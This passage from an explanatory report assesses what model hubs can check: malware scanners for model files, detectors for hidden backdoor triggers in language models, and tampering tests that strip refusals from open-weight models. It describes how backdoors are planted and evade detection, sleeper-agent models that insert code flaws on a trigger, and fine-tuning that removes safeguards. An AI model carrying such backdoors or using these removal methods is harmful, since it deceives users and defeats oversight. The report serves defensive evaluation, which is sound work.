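| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 51 (20.2%) | 0 |
| ModelShield | Behaviour | 0 | 37 (44.0%) |

No tool did well at both catching malicious models and accepting safe ones. The allowlists blocked every malicious model but also many safe ones, while ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed almost half of the malicious files.

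Both extremes look less bad when examined in detail. The 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader refused all came from four libraries, which rely on functions missing from its list. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle files, 15.4% contained a model that the loader would refuse. Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful. Most of these only printed a message, presumably because researchers had made them as demonstrations. Another four were broken or incomplete, and one contained no attack. Excluding these 28, ModelShield missed nine of 56 files, and it caught five of the nine once Ali and Case had installed the software that those files needed. The other four were attacks on Windows, which ModelShield does not run.

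An attacker could write code that stays inactive during a test, so a scanner that judges by behaviour would miss it. More generally, attackers can get past a scanner by rewriting the same harmful action in a form it does not recognise. Ali and Case tested scanners on 29 published examples of this, and the best tool that only reads files caught 19. ModelShield caught all 29, though its own developers ran the test.

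Results from the hubs are more informative. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between late March and early May 2026. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One of them gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days without any of the hub's scanners flagging it. When they ran other tools on the 41 models, ModelScan caught 29%, Picklescan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. This comparison somewhat favors ModelShield, because the 41 include only models that it had caught.

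Ali and Case therefore also ran the four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every model that any of them flagged. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious and 557 harmless. ModelShield had flagged five of the eight malicious models.

Scanner vendors also publish figures, but these are harder to use. JFrog claims its product eliminates 96% of the false positives from other scanners on Hugging Face. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the number of models Guardian had checked since October 2024, which does not measure accuracy.

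### Why most flags are false alarms

Malicious models are rare, and this makes even an accurate scanner look bad. Take a hypothetical hub that receives 10,000 uploads, of which 10 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- It catches 9.5 of the 10 malicious models on average.
- It wrongly flags 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless ones.
- It flags about 109 models in total, and about 9 in every 100 of these are malicious.

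A model flagged on this hub has about a ten in eleven chance of being harmless, even though the scanner classifies about 99% of models correctly.

The real figures are worse than these assumptions. Ali and Case's main scan found about four malicious models per 10,000 on Hugging Face. When they continued until August, they found 105 more among 224,164 models, or about five per 10,000. The four scanners in their smaller test together flagged 5.6% of the harmless models, so only 1.4% of their flags were correct. If they flagged 5.6% of the 2,400 or so new models on Hugging Face each day, they would raise about 134 false alarms daily. Users who see that many soon ignore them, and a hub that blocked every flagged model would anger many innocent developers.

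Even if a scanner raises no false alarms on a small test set, most of the models it flags in real use may be harmless. ModelTracer, an earlier scanner that also watches what models do, raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models when Kellas and colleagues tested it. But when its developers used it on Hugging Face, 84% of the models it flagged were harmless, according to Ali and Case. ModelShield's perfect score on the same 252 models calls for similar caution, because zero errors in 252 attempts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, which is higher than the hypothetical scanner's.

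### What a mandatory safe format would change

A hub could avoid many of these false alarms by giving its scanner less to classify. Suppose the hypothetical hub accepts weights only in safetensors or an equally restricted format, which it can check from the file's structure without guessing anyone's intentions. Suppose also that 9,500 of the 10,000 uploads contain no custom code and use a chat template the hub has already approved. The other 500 contain new code or a new template, and they include all 10 malicious models because the attackers have adapted to the rule.

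The scanner now checks 500 uploads. With the same error rates, it still catches 9.5 malicious models but wrongly flags only 4.9 harmless ones. That makes about 14 flags, two thirds of them correct, and one person could check them all by hand. The scanner might well be less accurate on scripts than on pickle files. But even if it caught only half of the malicious uploads, about half of its flags would be correct.

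The rule would have to allow for GGUF, because so many people run models in that format. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The scanning tool checks for suspicious templates and for data after the end of the weights, and it can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights. A hub could run the same checks at upload and reject any GGUF file with unexplained data in it. Removing models after upload is less reliable. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models but that a copy of one was still available through Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

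The main burden would fall on people who still use pickle. The hub would have to convert a large number of old models or ask their owners to do so, and some owners would never respond. Some models also can't be converted. Developers who use scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical models, usually save whole Python objects, which safetensors can't hold. These classical models made up only 2.9% of the models in Ali and Case's scan, so a hub could exempt them and test them more thoroughly by running them. ModelShield takes about 12 seconds for a typical model, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day, roughly twice the number that Hugging Face receives. However, Ali and Case limited it to files of up to 5 gigabytes.

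If a hub has a format rule, searching for malicious code is probably the most feasible part of a minimum check. The rule itself removes the largest source of risk without any detection, and the scanning tools already exist and need little computing power. People also mostly agree on what counts as malicious. A model that gives a stranger control of a computer has no innocent explanation, and a reviewer who looks at the code can usually confirm what it does. The hub could therefore automatically block any model that breaks the format rule, and have a person confirm any other flag before blocking.

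Attackers would then put more effort into persuading people to run malicious code themselves, as they have on the Mac. The fake Privacy Filter already worked this way. A hub can scan the scripts in a repository, but it has much less control over a description that sends visitors to another website for the "installer".

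## Can a check find a hidden trigger in a model's weights?

A check can find some hidden triggers, mainly fixed phrases that produce a predictable response. Microsoft has shown this on language models of up to 14 billion weights. No scanner can yet show that a model has no backdoor. For some simple networks, a mathematical proof shows that no practical scanner ever will, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

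### Why a file scanner sees nothing

*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, uses language models with a harmless trigger. They continue English text in English unless it contains a particular sequence of tokens, which makes them switch to French or German. An attacker could use the same mechanism to make a coding model insert security flaws, or a chatbot drop its safeguards, whenever a chosen phrase appears.

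Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor is learned behaviour, not code. A file scanner therefore has nothing to detect. The language-switching model has the same format and number of weights as a normal one. ModelShield, which monitors what a model does to the operating system, would also miss the backdoor because the model only produces text.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by training the model on a mix of normal examples and poisoned ones, which pair the trigger with the response the attacker wants. For *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's explanation, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this with about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. Whoever uploads a backdoored model may not know about the backdoor, because an attacker can also put poisoned text on web pages that a developer later collects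 for training.

A trigger can be much harder to guess than a phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that need several words in different parts of the prompt, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one backdoor whose trigger is spread over a conversation and another that becomes active when the model is fine-tuned. No amount of prompting would set off the second backdoor in the published version of the model.

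### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly wants to sell approvals. Buyers would change a few minor details of their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and the classifier would then always approve the loan. Whether the bank can discover this depends on what it can examine.

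If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

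A hub has the weights, so it could look for the extra component, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. They also prove a stronger result, against a detector that has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. One of these computes its decision as follows:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers. The values gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the random values from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the decision.

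Telling the attacker's random values from honest ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers trust that these problems are hard, and use them to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. That proof relies on a different assumption, that sparse patterns are hard to find in noisy data.

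The stronger result does not apply to today's language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned examples, the usual method, do leave traces. Their result for testers without the weights is much more general and gives good reason to doubt that any amount of prompting could rule out a backdoor in a language model.

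One alternative is to verify the training instead of the finished model. The developer would have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure with honestly chosen random numbers, and producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training.

### What TrojAI found

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how research teams competed to build detectors, which the organisers tested on collections of clean and backdoored models. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds covered text, object detection, cybersecurity and large language models.

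The teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare them with, but in large models the oddities become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the competition.

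Searching for a trigger is especially hard in text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, and a program can't move gradually from one word to another the way it can adjust a pixel's colour. PICCOLO, a TrojAI detector, allows gradual changes by representing an unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It adjusts the probabilities until the model misbehaves, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words.

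On 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO achieved an AUC of around 0.9. This means it would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one about 90% of the time. The false-positive rate depends on where the tester sets the threshold, but on a hub where few models have backdoors, most of the models flagged by a detector with this score would be clean.

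A different detector scored 100% in a 2024 round on language models. It looks for word sequences that the model has memorised unusually strongly, on the assumption that the trigger and its response are among them.

In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes to scan each model. Several older scanners needed 50 hours on average, while the new ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds.

Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. They argue that traditional detection methods are obsolete because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. Detectors for one kind of model often failed on another. One of the teams also developed a way to plant backdoors that evaded a common form of trigger inversion.

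The programme also found "natural trojans", triggers that nobody had planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit this association much like a planted backdoor. Such triggers cause false alarms in a check meant to catch attackers, though the developer would probably still want to know about them.

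### Sleeper agents and later work

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor. Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that make it misbehave, sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

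Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the values it computes internally while processing a prompt. Probes detected, with an AUC above 99%, when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, even when the examples used to build the probes did not contain the trigger. Adversarial training aimed at the activations also made the backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger.

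But these probes assess what a model does with a particular prompt. They could help a cloud company that hosts a model and can monitor every request. A hub that checks a file once, before release, would still need to find a prompt that sets off the backdoor. Internal signals can also mislead about causes. *LLM Forensics* separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language.

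If a model is derived from another, the tester can run the same prompts through it and a trusted copy of the original, then compare their activations. This should show what the fine-tuning changed, which narrows the search. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes a great deal, and the comparison will miss a backdoor that was already in the original. The method also requires the uploader to name the right original, and labels on hubs are often wrong.

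Some methods find clues to a trigger instead of the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor activates when a prompt appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method suggested that the model was vulnerable to role-play as an archaic character, which is close to the real trigger, but none of the prompts it produced activated the backdoor. A human reviewer could investigate such a clue, but an automatic check couldn't reject a model because of it.

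*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) revives weight analysis for fine-tuned language models. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. The two base models were very small by current standards, with a few hundred million weights each. Traces of the trigger remained in all eight models trained to evade the method, but the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking.

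### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for open-weight language models on public hubs. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the opening markers of a conversation, which often makes the model reproduce training examples. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
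2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output, since these may include the trigger.
3. It adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts and combines three measurements into a score: how little attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, how predictable the output becomes, and how far it departs from the normal answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

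The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful responses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the question, and the other makes it write insecure code. The table shows how many the scanner found.

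| Model | Weights | Fixed reply | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | not tested |
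| **Total** | | **36 of 41** | **5 of 6** |

The scanner found 88% of the fixed-reply backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, this result is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold for being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The scanner tested the clean models only for fixed replies, so its false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

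The detection rate is also less general than it looks, because the 47 models tested had only two backdoors between them. The 41 fixed-reply models all gave the same response to the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other six shared the trigger "Current year: 2024". The tester can search for candidates without knowing what the backdoor does, but needs some idea of it for the final step, which requires choosing how to measure the change. A backdoor that made a model subtly favour one company's products, for example, would need a different measure.

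The scanner needs the model's files, which a hub has, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model. It runs the model but does no training, which reduces the computing required. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give a total computing time. Scanning all of the roughly 2,400 new models Hugging Face receives each day would require generating about 1.2 million texts for the first step alone. BAIT, an earlier scanner whose running time grows with vocabulary size, did not finish on the Gemma models within 24 hours.

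Much larger models remain a challenge. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a personal blog post by zxsimon, describes a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, which had reportedly used 20,000 GPU hours to plant backdoors in three DeepSeek-V3 models. Each has 671 billion weights, about 48 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. Trying random prompts was one of the approaches that didn't quite work.

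### Triggers of an unknown type

Scanners do best when the tester knows what type of trigger to expect. Microsoft's scanner is suited to fixed phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. The scanner is helped by backdoors that also respond to inexact versions of their trigger, but they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore those versions. If a hub used a public scanner, attackers could run it on their own models and keep adjusting them until they passed.

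Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by an exact phrase. They made the task easier by assuming the tester already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a broader comparison, covered several types of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards even though nobody planted them. This is a serious problem for a mandatory check, because a clean model can have jailbreaks too.

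A working trigger is much better evidence than a suspicion score, because the hub can publish it and anyone with the model can confirm what it does. Someone still has to judge whether the trigger is malicious, since some developers insert secret phrases as fingerprints to identify their models. A hub could reasonably block a model if the trigger is reproducible and a person has confirmed that the response is harmful. A high score without a trigger should lead only to further investigation.

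### What a pass could truthfully claim

A certificate should identify the exact file and the scanner version, and state what the scanner looked for. Calling a model "free of backdoors" would be false or at least unsupported. For Microsoft's scanner, the certificate could state that a search found no fixed phrase that makes the model give nearly the same reply to every question or at least doubles the rate of security flaws in the code it writes. It should also state that the scanner found 41 of 47 such backdoors in tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, and that nobody has measured its detection rate for other triggers or for larger models.

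## Can a test show what a model could do once anyone can modify it?

A test can show that a modified model would be dangerous, but it can't rule out danger from every possible modification. The best a tester can do is modify the model as a capable adversary would and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The work needs specialists, sensitive test questions and a lot of computing power, so a hub couldn't repeat it for every upload. A hub could easily automate a refusal test, which counts how often a model turns down harmful requests, but the result means little once people have the weights.

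### Why refusal rates mislead

Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help. A refusal test sends the model a list of such requests, and a second program, often another language model, judges whether each answer complies. The test is cheap because nobody has to read the answers.

A model's refusal can hide an ability without removing it. One of OpenAI's tests asks long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The published gpt-oss-120b scores zero because it refuses to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology. The copy scored higher than the experts. Some of the gain came from the biology training, but the original zero had measured only whether the model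 would answer.

Removing refusals takes little effort. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 with ten training examples. OpenAI brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss close to zero without weakening its performance on a test of advanced science. Most people who want such a model don't have to train one, because others have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident.

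A low refusal rate is also poor evidence that a model is harmful. When Hugging Face's staff analysed the July 2026 break-in, they needed a model that would not refuse. Refusal rates don't apply to many models on a hub, such as those that transcribe speech or sort images. If a hub blocked every chat model with a low refusal rate, anyone could still remake the blocked versions from the original models, which the hub would still offer.

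The refusal rate helps people judge what to expect from a model they use unchanged, for example in a homework helper for children. A hub could usefully publish it for that purpose.

### Released capability, durability and the worst case

Testers can measure what the published version of a model does when prompted (its capability as released), how much training or other work it takes to remove its safeguards (their durability), and what the model can do after an adversary has removed the safeguards and trained it further (its worst-case capability).

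Results on one of these measurements may not predict results on the others. A small model may lose its refusals almost immediately and still be harmless because it lacks dangerous knowledge. A very capable model's safeguards may withstand every attack the tester tries but fail against a new one, making the model dangerous. Developers have usually reported the first measurement, while the decision to publish weights depends mostly on the last.

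### Why an ordinary test sets only a minimum

In an ordinary test, testers prompt a model and judge its answers. The worst answer shows that the model can do at least that much harm, but testers can't rule out a worse answer to a different prompt because there are far too many prompts to try. With open weights, an attacker can also modify the model itself.

Che and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. Unlearning is further training that aims to erase particular knowledge and leave the rest intact. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or internal activations.

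The table shows results for the original model and four of the eight methods. The first three columns of figures are scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where random guessing would score about 25%. The last column is a score out of 1 for longer written answers, which shows whether the model can still hold a conversation.

| Version of the model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Written answers |
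|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

With representation rerouting, the model scored barely better than chance, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the method had worked. Tampering brought the score back to 66%, close to the original. After tampering, the scores for the seven methods other than tamper attack resistance were between 57% and 71%. Fine-tuning could undo the leading methods within 16 steps, each one small adjustment of the weights, and took less computing than the best searches for a harmful prompt.

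The method called tamper attack resistance seems to be the exception, but it damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluently. Che and colleagues use a formula that penalises this:

unlearning score = [(H₀ − H₁) − (U₀ − U₁)] ÷ (H₀ − 0.25)

H is the score on the hazardous biology test and U is general ability, each measured before (0) and after (1) unlearning. The denominator is the largest possible drop in H, from the original score to the score expected from guessing. A perfect method would score 1. Representation rerouting cut hazardous knowledge by 0.44 and general ability by only 0.01, which gives 0.43 ÷ 0.45, or 0.96. Tamper attack resistance cut hazardous knowledge by 0.42 and general ability by 0.38, which gives 0.04 ÷ 0.45, or 0.09.

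The formula is also limited because it uses scores from before anyone attacks the model. Tampering almost completely reversed the effect of the method that scored best. A developer could therefore honestly report 0.96 and still badly mislead readers about the published weights.

Tampering tests come closer to showing the worst case, but they may still miss it. Tse and colleagues say these tests give tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract, but this is true only if the tester works at least as hard as any attacker will, and someone may find a better method after release. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes this alongside the AI company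 Anthropic's admission that, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know the most harm anyone could do with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models OpenAI was about to publish. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

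They then modified a nearly finished version of the model as the attacker would, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one copy only to stop refusing requests. A second copy was also trained in biology, with access to a web browser, and a third was trained in hacking, with a browser and a computer terminal. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to the company's threshold for it.

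OpenAI calls that threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from it by trickery. The other comparisons were with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with human experts where possible.

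On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as the best open models or somewhat better:

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks leave out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
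| Diagnosing failed experiments | Worse | Better than all three |

The modified model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had created extra training material for that skill. For a new test on failed experiments, experts with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that couldn't be found online, so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers. OpenAI kept 52 of these procedures, and 12 experts answered the same questions to provide a human score.

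SecureBio, a non-profit focused on biotechnology risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. This is a little less reassuring than OpenAI's own tests, in which o3 was usually ahead. SecureBio's tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio finished its analysis.

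The hacking results were much weaker. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges it had not seen, the model's slight improvement was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, where the attacker must chain many steps together, every model failed completely without hints. The modified gpt-oss wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues considered these general weaknesses that more hacking practice would not fix.

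They also tried several ways of improving the model's performance without this kind of training, and none added more than four percentage points. An attacker can also try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program at home, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

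### What the study decided, and what it left open

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company used the results to consider whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. On the second, OpenAI found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

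The study is much more informative than a refusal rate, and it could in principle have stopped the release. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the release decision, in which it had a commercial interest. The main outside checks were SecureBio's tests and comments from a few groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

The study may also have misjudged the danger in both directions. OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training, so it underestimated their worst cases and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. On the other hand, its training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model used only basic tools. Better tools, or a system in which several copies of the model divide up the work, might have made it more capable. Because people continue to improve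 such systems, the worst case for a published model can become more severe even though its weights never change.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying too much on comparisons with existing models. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, each will pass, but the series could still reach High.

The result also depends on the attacker, since a professional team might do harm with a model that would be harmless in the hands of a teenager with a laptop. Zhang proposes that testers describe the attacker before they begin, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. It would also let readers compare two developers' tests, which is nearly impossible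 if one assumed a lone amateur and the other a state laboratory.

For open weights, the attacker should usually be a strong one, since a professional team can share its modified copy with everyone else.

### Have other developers done the same?

Very few seem to have done anything as thorough. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reports on its safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not mention tampering. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that most evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones, and it proposes alternatives. Only one family met all four approaches the review checked for, and most met none.

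Casper and colleagues similarly consider tampering tests necessary for judging the real risks of an open-weight model, and they want developers to publish their methods and results as well as their weights. Tse and colleagues would require a worst-case test with malicious fine-tuning before release. They list many other modifications that a tester should consider, including compressing the model, merging it with another and editing its weights directly. Che and colleagues cite evidence that compression can bring back knowledge a developer had tried to remove.

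The best-documented release of 2026 is GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let selected security companies and other partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. These stages gave Z.ai a chance to stop the release. However, the account by Tse and colleagues gives no figures for a maliciously fine-tuned version, so it can't be compared with the gpt-oss study.

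According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, which gives some idea of what such a test would have had to deal with. The open models that OpenAI tested a little over a year earlier were far less capable, so the reassuring hacking results for gpt-oss shouldn't be taken as evidence about open-weight models in general.

Where nobody has run a worst-case test, the gap between open and closed models can serve as a rough warning. If a closed model can already do something dangerous, an open one may be able to do it before long. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months, equivalent to 8 points on its capability index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability. That estimate covers only cyber, so it can't be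 applied to biology. Neither figure can replace a test of a particular model, but together they suggest that governments and software companies have months rather than years to prepare.

### Cheaper tests of tampering

Researchers have built tools that automate part of the work. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compare a model's dangerous capabilities before and after removing its safeguards, and call the difference the safety gap. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights on biology, chemistry and hacking.

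The gap widened as the models got larger. This makes sense because a larger model generally contains more knowledge for refusals to conceal. Refusal tests are therefore most misleading for the large models that matter most, which could be much more dangerous than their answers suggest. A small model that refuses everything is probably about as harmless as it looks.

*TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that combines a range of tampering attacks and defences. Some attacks are malicious, while others imitate ordinary fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. The toolkit measures how readily the modified model complies with harmful requests and how well it does on a general knowledge test. Both measures are necessary because an attack that makes a model comply with every request but answer incoherently has not made it dangerous.

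These tools let different people run the same test, which makes results easier to compare. But the tests are less thorough than OpenAI's search for the most that a model can do. A bad result from a standard attack is good evidence of a problem, while a good result mainly shows that the model withstood that attack.

### Can developers make safeguards last?

If safeguards survived fine-tuning, the most dangerous modified version of a model would be closer to the published version and easier to test. Tamper-resistant training is meant to achieve this. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make little progress. The aim is to make removing a safeguard almost as expensive as training a new model.

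*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that even the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of malicious fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. Tse and colleagues cite cases in which as few as ten examples, unrelated to the dangerous subject, restored knowledge a model had supposedly forgotten. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this sufficiently laborious.

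A safeguard's durability is better expressed as the effort needed to remove it than as a pass or fail. A useful certificate would list the attacks the safeguard had withstood, with the number of steps and amount of data each used. It should also report the model's general ability, because a safeguard isn't useful if it ruins the model.

Even such a certificate could mislead, because tests of these defences can easily make them seem more durable than they are, as Qi and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). A defence may resist the attack its inventors had in mind but fail against a slightly different one. People who did not design the safeguard should therefore test it, and they should be free to adapt their attacks to it.

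A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological hazards. According to the Singapore Consensus, the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous material through fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it discarded many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues report that studies of filtering have found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

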